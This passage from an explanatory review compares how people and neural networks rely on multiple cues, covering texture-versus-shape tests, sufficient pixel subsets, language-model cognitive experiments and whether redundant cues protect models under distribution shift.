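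Blocking probably comes partly from deliberate reasoning. Someone who expects two harmful foods to cause a worse reaction together can infer that beans are probably harmless if apples with beans cause no worse a reaction than apples alone. Thorwart and Livesey report that blocking gets stronger when experimenters teach people that effects add up in this way. Blocking doesn't appear in some other tasks, such as the virtual maze that healthy adults navigated in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*.

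### Shape in word learning

Children learning words face the same problem as a classifier whose cues all agree. Suppose an adult shows a child a green cube and calls it a "dax". The word could refer to the colour, the shape or the combination. Experimenters can test which cue the child relies on by offering one object that matches only in shape and another that matches only in colour. Allen and colleagues cite research going back to the 1980s showing that people, from a very young age, tend to extend the name by shape rather than by colour or texture. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*.

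Children's shape bias in word learning is a preference for one cue over others that fit the examples equally well. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on geometric figures also had a preferred cue, but it was colour. If we wanted such a network to learn words as children do, we would want it to prefer shape, but not necessarily to use more cues. This supports the argument that people define the task, because a speaker who expects listeners to generalise by shape can teach a new word with very few examples.

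### One reason or many

Take-the-best, which decides by the first cue on which two options differ, is also a theory of how people choose. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tested it against other theories. Participants chose between two products using ratings from several experts, and the researchers told them how reliable each expert was. A system of language-model agents proposed the theories, designed experiments to distinguish between them and ran the experiments on people online.

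In one series of ten experiments with 250 participants, each rating was 0 or 1. The theory that best predicted choices was that people add up the ratings, weighting each one by the expert's reliability raised to a power k, which varies from person to person. The table applies this rule to four experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, when the most reliable expert favours one product and the other three favour the other.

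| k | Weight of the best expert | Combined weight of the other three | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Tallying |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | Weighing by reliability |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | Take-the-best |

One-reason choice is therefore one extreme of a range that also includes weighing all cues equally. Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory on data from an older study by other researchers, which used the same four reliabilities. The average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of choices was 0.038 for the new theory, 0.054 for weighing by reliability, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. They did not fit k to each participant, so the results don't show how many people choose by one reason.

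In another series of ten experiments, the experts gave numerical ratings. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on these experiments of 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying, compared with 0.018 to 0.034 for four theories that weigh several cues. According to one of the four, which has an error of 0.021, people consider the experts in order of reliability and are more likely to stop at one, and rely on that expert alone, if the expert's ratings differ greatly between the products. If they don't stop, they add up the weighted ratings.

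People in these experiments mostly weighed several cues, but the ratings were all on the screen, so looking at another one took almost no effort. People who had to pay for each rating or remember it would have more reason to stop early, and these experiments don't test that.

### Human-like and redundant are different targets

People use many cues in some tasks and few in others. A model that copied them would combine sight and touch when judging size, but it might learn little about a second warning signal when the first was already reliable. It would then lack a backup in some cases where, on the fragility argument, it should have one.

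A model can also use redundant cues without being human-like. It could base its answer on a hundred faint pixel patterns, any ten of which would be enough, and still answer correctly after losing ninety. People would recognise none of the patterns, so an overseer would find it hard to predict when the remaining ten might fail.

A developer who wants a model to use the same cues as people and also to cope with losing a cue has to pursue these goals separately, and sometimes has to choose between them. If a sensor might break, a second cue is useful whether or not a person would have learned it. When a model learns a new word from one example, choosing the cue a person would choose matters more than having a backup.

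### When people's cues are wrong

One objection is that people often rely on bad evidence. Xie and Alanwar describe the Stroop effect, in which the meaning of a colour word interferes with naming its ink colour. In the original experiment, people took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 such words and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. People also tend to see two flashes when a single flash comes with two beeps. A model that copied human cue use exactly would make the same errors, and one trained on human hiring decisions would also copy any prejudice in them.

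The cues people use can be incomplete too. Doctors can't use a pattern in a scan that is too faint for them to see, even if it predicts disease in every hospital. People also differ in which cues they learn from. Ongchoco and colleagues found that participants who more readily saw a purpose in unrelated events, such as a power cut followed by a pay rise, tended to show weaker blocking, meaning they learned more from redundant cues than others did, when nobody had taught them that effects add up. It isn't obvious that a model should imitate these participants.

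Defenders of the human standard can reply that it is based on the behaviour people intend, which neither their habits nor accuracy alone can define. A model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube may score very well on a hospital's records without doing what the doctors want. People who learned that the picture of the ridge was false would want a measuring system to rely on touch, even if they had trusted their eyes. By this standard, people's considered view of the task matters more than the cue they happened to use.

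This is a good reply, but it rests mainly on the argument that people define the task. That argument covers what a model should do in new cases but not which cues it should use. A cancer detector could do what its makers intended by using a pattern that no doctor can see. Its makers could not then cite the robustness of human perception as evidence that it would keep working, and doctors could not easily predict where it would fail. They would have to test it under the conditions in which they meant to use it.

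## Do models use fewer cues than people?

The worry about fragility and the case for human cue use both start from the idea that models rely on fewer cues than people do. Nobody can directly count the cues behind a decision, so researchers set cues against each other, weaken them one at a time, or search for the smallest part of an input that is enough for an answer. These tests sometimes give conflicting results for the same network.

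### A cat with elephant skin

In a *cue-conflict test*, two cues point to different answers and the experimenter sees which one determines the response. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known example. It tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual design for recognising images, that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images were made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One showed a cat with the skin of an elephant.

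They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 conflict images. Four standard networks had already classified all the original pictures correctly. Ten people saw each conflict image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

When people chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

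People and networks preferred different cues, but this doesn't show that either used fewer. Each had to give a single answer per image, so a person who gave shape 60% of the weight and texture 40% could still choose the shape every time. A person or network that strongly prefers one cue when the two conflict may still use both on ordinary pictures, where the cues agree. The reported percentages also leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

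An earlier, simpler experiment tested people and networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people. But they had not been trained on pictures like these, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs.

### Problems with the conflict images

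*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of this test. The repainting transferred colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so a network that answered "elephant" may not have been relying on texture alone. The repainting also covered the background, which favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from across the picture. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

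Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the cues are hard to recognise. They measured how far 88 people agreed about what they saw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they couldn't identify the textures.

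The usual score is also a ratio, which hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names them on 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels are available. Kim and colleagues averaged over many convolutional networks and found that the networks named the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21% when all of ImageNet's labels were available. With a restricted list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the score for shape would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

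Kim and colleagues built a replacement that tests each cue separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. On average, convolutional networks correctly named 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The test measures sensitivity to each cue better than a ratio does, but because it tests the two cues on different categories, it doesn't show which one a network would use for the same object.

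### Removing one cue at a time

A *suppression test* removes or weakens one cue and measures the loss of accuracy. Burgert and colleagues ran one on people and networks, using 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and its local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

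Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any picture, for a fifth of a second. They then chose from a list of category names, which avoided the problem with the icons. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
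| ResNet-50, older training recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in images, though a network that relied mainly on texture should have done badly. ResNet-50 did far worse when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture, and that the conflict images may have measured a reliance on local shape instead.

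The older ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy than people did in every column. A model that used only one cue would lose a lot of accuracy when that cue was removed and none when the others were, so ResNet-50 probably used several cues but was less able than people to do without any one of them. EfficientNet comes closer to the one-cue pattern, because it kept at least 87% of its accuracy in three columns and only 24% in the fourth.

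The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar images, because modern training recipes often distort pictures in ways that resemble the test. CLIP came within half a point of people on local shape and within about three points on texture. On this test, older networks depended much more on particular cues than people did, but at least one newer model did not.

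When a cue is removed, a small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose one classifier uses only shape, and another uses shape and texture but can manage with either. If an experimenter smooths away the texture, both keep their full accuracy, the first because it never used texture and the second because it can still use shape. People's accuracy barely fell when the pictures were turned grey, which could be because they had other cues to replace colour or because colour hardly matters for recognising clocks and bicycles.

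Suppressing several cues at once can help distinguish these cases. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at a time, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. They didn't run this test on people, so we can't compare how many backup cues networks and people have.

The answer also varies with the kind of image. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on other kinds and found that it relied more on texture for aerial and satellite images and more on colour for medical ones. The reliance on texture makes sense if a field of crops is easier to recognise by its surface than by its outline. A model that uses mainly texture there may be using the same cue an expert would.

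### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the transformations in a suppression test may not be equally strong. If shuffling 36 pieces destroys more useful information than smoothing does, a network will lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relies equally on shape and texture.

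They therefore estimated how much each transformation blurred the differences between categories. First they described every picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different positions and scales. From the undamaged pictures, they then worked out which combinations of these measurements best separated the 16 categories. In that space, J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage done by a transformation is

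damage = 1 − J(transformed) / J(original).

If J falls from 3 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture by blurring the pictures and shape by warping them. They varied the strength of both and compared networks' accuracy at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks did worse on the blurred pictures than on the warped ones, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite.

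Matching the damage may not have caused the reversal, since the transformations also differed. In a preliminary comparison that didn't match the damage, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. Blurring also affects shape. By one of the study's measures, it preserved only 57% of the original edge structure, whereas Burgert and colleagues had chosen a filter that preserves edges better.

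The damage score also depends on the measurements it is calculated from. Two transformations with equal scores might remove different amounts of the information that a network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result holds only for the transformations, networks and measurements they used. They didn't test people on the task, so the study can't show whether networks rely on texture more than people do.

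Researchers still disagree about texture and shape, including about what counts as texture. But in both studies, transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks, whether the researchers weakened shape or texture. This result is better evidence of how well models perform without a cue than either study's ranking of the two cues is.

### How little of a picture is enough

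Another approach is to look for the minimal sets of pixels introduced earlier, which Carter and colleagues call *sufficient input subsets*. They searched CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 32 × 32 pixels, as follows:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and note how confident the network still is.
2. Permanently mask the pixel that made the least difference.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the network's confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 99%.

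This takes about 525,000 runs of the network for one small picture (1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 and so on). It would take about four billion for an ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used a faster, approximate search on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, networks needed on average less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. People scored only 19.2% on fragments of about this size. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of the picture for 90% confidence, and those pixels often weren't on the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included the bamboo.

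Different networks needed different pixels. A second copy of one network failed on the first copy's fragments, and two networks of other designs did almost as badly on them, scoring 27.5% and 29.2%. So it can be misleading to speak of the cues that "models" use, because two networks with similar scores may share few cues.

The subsets were also smaller for pictures that the networks got wrong than for those they got right. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the pictures they got wrong, and a less confident network should, all else equal, need more pixels to reach a given level of confidence. The result fits the idea that decisions based on little evidence are less reliable, but it is only a correlation. Some other property of the difficult pictures could explain both the errors and the small subsets. Combining several networks improved accuracy and made the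 subsets larger.

### One small subset or many

A small sufficient subset shows that a network can decide from very little, but not that it has nothing else to go on. Two networks might each need only 5% of a picture. The first might need one particular set of pixels, while the second could use any one of 20 separate sets that together make up the picture. The search would return 5% for both, although the second network could lose any 19 of its 20 sets and still answer correctly.

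Carter and colleagues found some evidence that a picture can contain more than one sufficient subset of pixels. Their two search methods picked out pixels in different parts of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and both sets were sufficient. The sets may overlap, so they aren't necessarily independent. Carter and colleagues also describe how to find subsets that don't overlap, by masking the first subset, searching the rest of the picture, and repeating until what remains is no longer sufficient. But they stopped after the first subset for each CIFAR-10 picture. Counting the others would be a better measure of redundancy than the size of the first.

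Even that count would be of sets of pixels rather than cues. A cow classifier might be able to label a picture "cow" from the grass in the left corner alone, or from the grass in the right corner alone. Those are two separate subsets of pixels, but they carry the same cue, and both are missing from a photo of a cow on a beach.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because the search chose the pixels to suit the networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this can matter. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who could name the object fell by 71 percentage points on average. The drop was only 14 points for computer vision systems tested on the same crops, and the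 earlier researchers concluded that people used features that the systems lacked.

When Funke and colleagues let a network choose the crops instead, its confidence in the right answer fell by 99 points at the last step. So people and networks can both recognise an object from a small piece, and both fail suddenly when the piece gets too small, but they need different pieces. If people had chosen the 5% of pixels in Carter and colleagues' experiment, people would probably have scored above 19.2% and the networks below 95%.

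Funke and colleagues also describe a cue that is sufficient for a task but that a particular network may not use. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines, and it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. Another network, which could process only small patches of the picture, was right almost 90% of the time without following the outline all the way round, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line.

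ResNet-50 probably didn't depend much on that shortcut, because it still did well after the researchers added short lines to the distractors, while the patch network failed. It didn't seem to have learned what people mean by a closed outline either. When the researchers changed the line colour, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while people were right 91% of the time with white lines instead of black.

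### Is 41 likely?

Researchers can compare language models with people by giving both the same problems. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. In one experiment, participants see some numbers generated by an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said it was likely in all ten runs, and explained that all the numbers were odd.

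There are at least two cues here: whether the numbers are odd and how large they are. Suppose the numbers can go up to 100 and there are only two possible programs. One picks randomly from the 50 odd numbers, and the other from the 25 numbers from 15 to 39. The second program was eight times as likely to produce these three numbers in order, with a chance of (1/25)³ compared with (1/50)³. If the two programs seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that 41 is possible is now only one in nine. This estimate is too low because many other ranges would fit the three numbers, and some of them include 41. But it shows that people could have said no without overlooking that the numbers were odd.

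Wu and colleagues think people hedge between the rule and the similarity of the numbers, while the models commit to the first compact rule that fits. If so, this is a clear case of models using fewer cues than people. In another of their examples, a cloth covers an object, and the participant has to say whether a bicycle or a table is underneath. Of 29 people, 97% chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in every run, and Claude did in nine runs out of ten. The models described the cloth's outline as if it were the object's, whereas people can allow for the way cloth settles.

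But the researchers picked these examples because the models and people disagreed strongly on them, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Across all the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% for one group of participants predicting another. That gap may not come from models using fewer cues, because most of the experiments weren't designed to show how many cues anyone used, and models can differ from people for other reasons.

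Repeated runs of one model also tend to vary less than answers from different people. A model that assigned 41 a probability of only 70% might still answer yes every time. Answers from repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.7 varied 10% as much as people's answers did, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% for GPT-5.2. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemini to predict how a group of people would answer, its predictions were much closer to the real spread than its own repeated answers were, so it evidently had some information about the alternatives that those answers didn't reflect. This resembles the earlier distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a model considered only one cue.

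The explanations are weak evidence too. A model that mentions only that the numbers are odd may also have been influenced by something else, just as a person may give one reason for a decision that had several. A better test would keep all the numbers odd and vary how far the new number was from the others. If the model's confidence never changed, it would be ignoring the numbers' size.

### Weighing a picture against a sentence

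Xie and Alanwar ran a test of this kind on six vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture of the marker and a sentence giving a range for its position. The blur of the picture and the width of the range varied, and on some trials the two cues disagreed slightly. The researchers compared the weight each model gave the picture with the weight required by the reliability rule that people roughly follow.

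The slope is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly, because its actual weight rises by the same amount as the ideal one, and 0 for a model that never adjusts. All six models adjusted in the right direction, with slopes from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. So they used both cues across the experiment, but most adjusted much less than they should have.

The models may not have used both cues on the same trial. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly copied the middle of the range in the sentence. Suppose the picture puts the marker at 0.50 and the sentence puts it at 0.60. A model that gives the picture a weight of 0.3 and the sentence a weight of 0.7 answers 0.57 every time. A model that copies the sentence on 70% of trials and reads the picture on the rest also averages 0.57, but it uses only one cue per trial and gets none of the extra precision that comes from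 combining them.

The models' preferences also depend on how researchers present the cues. Allen and colleagues gave three vision-language models the same word-learning problem that children face. Like children, the models on average extended new names by shape rather than colour. This preference was usually stronger when they learned from pictures than from descriptions. When the description mentioned colour before shape, the models relied on shape less. A test with only one wording could therefore give the wrong idea of which cue a model prefers.

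Xie and Alanwar also found a case where a model almost completely ignored a cue. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a system that controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. In one set of tasks, the scene was always the same, so only the instruction identified the task. When they swapped in a different instruction, the robot followed it 97% of the time. In another set, the layout of the objects had also identified the task during training. There the robot followed a swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and almost always did the task that matched the layout.

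Another system, π₀.₅, still made some use of the instruction in the second set. It did the instructed task 28% of the time, the layout's task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. Although π₀.₅ used both cues, it could not reliably do without the instruction. With gibberish in place of the instruction, it succeeded 62% to 72% of the time, while the system that had learned to ignore instructions succeeded at least 97% of the time.

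The researchers then tried to make a robot system rely on a new cue. They painted a coloured square on every training picture to identify the task, but the system hardly learned to use it. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the system followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a system that had never seen the squares. It could already follow instructions before this training, so the square gave it little new information. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned nothing about a light once a noise predicted the shock.

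The tests measure different things, and none of them gives a total number of cues for either people or models:

| Test | What it measures | What it found | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Which cue wins when two disagree | People mostly chose shape, older networks mostly texture | How many cues either uses when the cues agree |
| Suppression | Accuracy lost without one cue | Older networks lost more than people, CLIP only slightly more | Whether a small loss means an unused cue or a good backup |
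| Suppression with matched damage | Accuracy lost at similar levels of damage | Five convolutional networks lost more from blurring than from bending | How people compare |
| Sufficient subsets | How little of a picture is enough | Less than 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, on average | How many other subsets would also be enough |
| Number game | Whether a new number seems to fit | Three models always accepted a number that most people rejected | How typical this is, or whether the models considered alternatives |
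| Picture against sentence | How weights change with reliability | Six models adjusted in the right direction, but too little | From the average weights alone, whether a model blends cues or switches between them |

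## Do extra cues protect a model under shift?

An extra cue protects a model only if it tends to keep working when the other cues fail. A suppression test usually damages one cue at a time, but a new camera or location can damage several at once.

### Ten cues with shared errors

Suppose n cues each give an estimate of the same quantity, such as the length of a bird. Each estimate is right on average and has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two cues have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors has a variance of ns² from the individual cues plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

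s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The table shows this variance when s² is 1.

| Number of cues | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

Ten cues with independent errors cut the variance to a tenth of a single cue's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten cues do slightly worse than two independent ones, and no number of cues can bring the variance below half of a single cue's.

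Under a distribution shift, the benefit of extra cues depends on how correlated their errors are after the shift, which the training data may not reveal. Mistakes about a bird's shape, plumage and bill might be mostly unrelated on clear days, but fog blurs all three. Water, reeds and boats are separate cues for a duck, but all of them are missing when the duck is in a car park. If r is 0 in training and 0.9 afterwards, the variance for ten cues rises from 0.10 to 0.91, even if no single cue has become less accurate. The formula also assumes that the errors average to zero. If a shift pushes every cue in the same wrong direction, averaging doesn't reduce that part of the error.

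### Thirty-two coloured patches

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared cues that fail separately with cues that fail together. The researchers added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. In training, the digit determined each patch's colour, so the first patch might be white on every 5 and the second yellow. In the test pictures, each patch had a probability p of taking one of ten colours at random instead. This happened to each patch independently in one version of the data, while in the other all 32 patches were identical and so failed together.

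| Probability of failure (p) | Accuracy, patches fail separately | Accuracy, patches fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.8% | 54.9% |
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 26.0% | 19.3% |

This experiment comes close to changing the number of cues without changing their quality, because each patch was equally reliable in both versions. The study of causal cues on 16 tasks changed both. But the patch experiment varied how many independent cues the pictures offered, not how many a network used.

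The networks used only some of the available cues. When the patches failed together, a classifier that used only colour would have been right 55% of the time at p = 0.5, almost exactly the networks' score. The shape of the digit, the one cue that never failed, seems to have had almost no influence. When the patches failed separately, a simple vote of all 32 would have been right about 99% of the time at p = 0.7, but the networks scored only 71%. Lin and colleagues blacked out patches and found that each network relied on a subset of them, which differed between networks with different random starting points.

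Averaging the outputs of several networks should therefore use more patches. At p = 0.7, accuracy rose from 71.7% for one network to 78.9% for two and 86.8% for 16. When the patches were identical, 16 networks did no better than one, so averaging didn't help by itself. This comparison is closer to varying the number of cues used, although the researchers didn't set that number directly.

### Averaging two models

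The same group studied a larger case using CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but can lower it on unusual pictures, such as sketches. An existing method averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the two | 81.7% | 63.0% |

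The averaged model was right on many pictures that both original models got wrong. Lin and colleagues explain this with an example about dogs, cows and camels. In training, the dogs are black and indoors, the cows are on grass, and the camels have brown fur. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model scores "cow" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the second scores "camel" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. Averaging the scores gives 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, because shape supports "dog" in both models while the unstable cues support different wrong answers.

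This wouldn't work with only two classes, because two models that were both wrong would give the same wrong answer, and so would the average of their outputs.

In a simulation with three classes, each of two models used two stable cues and three unstable ones. After the shift, each unstable cue had a 90% chance of taking a random value. One model was right about 87% of the time, and the two combined were right about 97%. Combining them doubled the number of cues without changing the proportion of stable ones, so the gain came from having more cues.

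That result depends on the unstable cues failing independently. It also measures average accuracy over many random shifts, whereas the causal researchers' guarantee covers the worst case. If a shift made all six unstable cues point to the same wrong class, they would outweigh the four stable ones. Adding cues doesn't always help on average, either. In one of the researchers' examples, a model that used five stable cues did worse when combined with one that used none.

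### Cues that training leaves out

If networks with different random seeds learn different cues, a single network must be missing some useful ones. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) measured how much this matters when the task changes. They trained the same image network, ResNet-50, several times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then joined the networks' final internal activity, or *representations*, into one list of numbers and trained a linear classifier on it for a new task. The last column of the table gives accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

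| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four networks trained together | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

The wide network and the ten separate ones did equally well on ImageNet, but the ten were 11 points better on the new task, with fewer parameters. Four networks trained together did worse than four trained separately, even though the structure was the same. In the jointly trained groups, the predictions depended almost entirely on one network, and the members' ImageNet accuracy differed by up to 73 points. This fits the fragility argument that training puts little pressure on a network to learn more cues once the ones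 it has are enough.

Training can also discard cues that a network has learned. When the researchers joined five snapshots from a single training run, the combination did much better than the best single snapshot on tasks with only a few examples. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, may contribute to this loss of cues. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when the same representation was used to classify CIFAR-100, a related task with more categories, accuracy was only 29.2%, compared with 49.7% without the penalty. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by only three points.

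Most of these tests gave the linear classifier labelled examples of the new task, so it could pick out whichever cues worked there. A model that faces a shift after deployment doesn't get those examples. A test on tissue images from five hospitals is therefore more relevant. The researchers trained models to detect tumours on images from three of the hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models that started from one network averaged 66.6% accuracy, and models that started from 20 joined networks averaged 76.5%. The standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5, so the result also depended much less on the random seed.

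In the 2026 thesis described earlier, Yunis again found that representations from several separately trained networks transferred much better than those from a single network with more parameters.

### Several shortcuts at once

The extra cues that a model picks up may themselves be shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. These are the results for an ordinary network:

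| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.6% |
| Unusual background only | 82.3% |
| Unusual object only | 86.4% |
| Unusual background and object | 28.4% |

The network coped fairly well when one of the two shortcuts failed, but not when both did. Reducing its reliance on just one of them made it more vulnerable when the other failed. When Li and colleagues used labels for the background to minimise the error on the worst group, the loss from an unusual background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss from an unusual object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. Using labels for the object had the reverse effect. They compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. Using labels for both the background and the object reduced both losses.

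Ordinary datasets contain several shortcuts too. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy across all categories from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30.

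Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a simple explanation for the Whac-A-Mole effect. In a linear model, each cue adds to the score if it points to the right answer and subtracts from it if it points to the wrong one. The answer is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the car itself has a weight of 2, the background 4 and the object 3:

| Picture | Ordinary model | Background suppressed | Both suppressed |
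|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual background only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual object only | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Unusual background and object | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Suppressing the background makes the model wrong on pictures with an unusual object, because the background no longer outweighs the misleading object. The object's own weight hasn't changed, so a larger loss from an unusual object doesn't prove that the model relies on the object more than before. The lowest score in each column rises from −5 to −1 to 2, so in this model suppressing a shortcut never makes the worst case worse, even though it hurts some other cases. Suppressing every shortcut is unnecessary, because the model is always right once the car's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts.

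Alavi tested the idea on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each matched the animal 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on familiar data but 0% when all four shortcuts pointed to the wrong animal. Only about six in a million familiar pictures would have all four wrong, so a normal test set would almost never include one. Suppressing all four shortcuts raised the worst score to 70.9%, close to the 73% or so achievable from the animal alone. But when only some had been suppressed, also suppressing one that pointed to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points on pictures where another shortcut was misleading.

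Redundancy can also hide the shortcuts from a tester. In a version with eight shortcuts, randomising one of them rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the network's score found all eight in every run. So when a network passes a suppression test because it has a backup, the backup may be another shortcut.

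Adding a weaker shortcut to a strong one can help a model generalise better than it would with the strong one alone. In *MiMu* (2025), a model trained on pictures with a misleading background generalised poorly, and one trained on pictures with misleading watermarks did better. A model trained with both performed between the two, because it relied less on the background. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' argument that each unstable cue does less harm when others are present.

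### Models trained to disagree

Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data but disagree on other inputs, in the hope that one has learned the right cue. Teney, Lee and Pagliardini each led work on this in 2022. According to Lin and colleagues, Teney's group trained a set of diverse models and then selected the best one for the new conditions.

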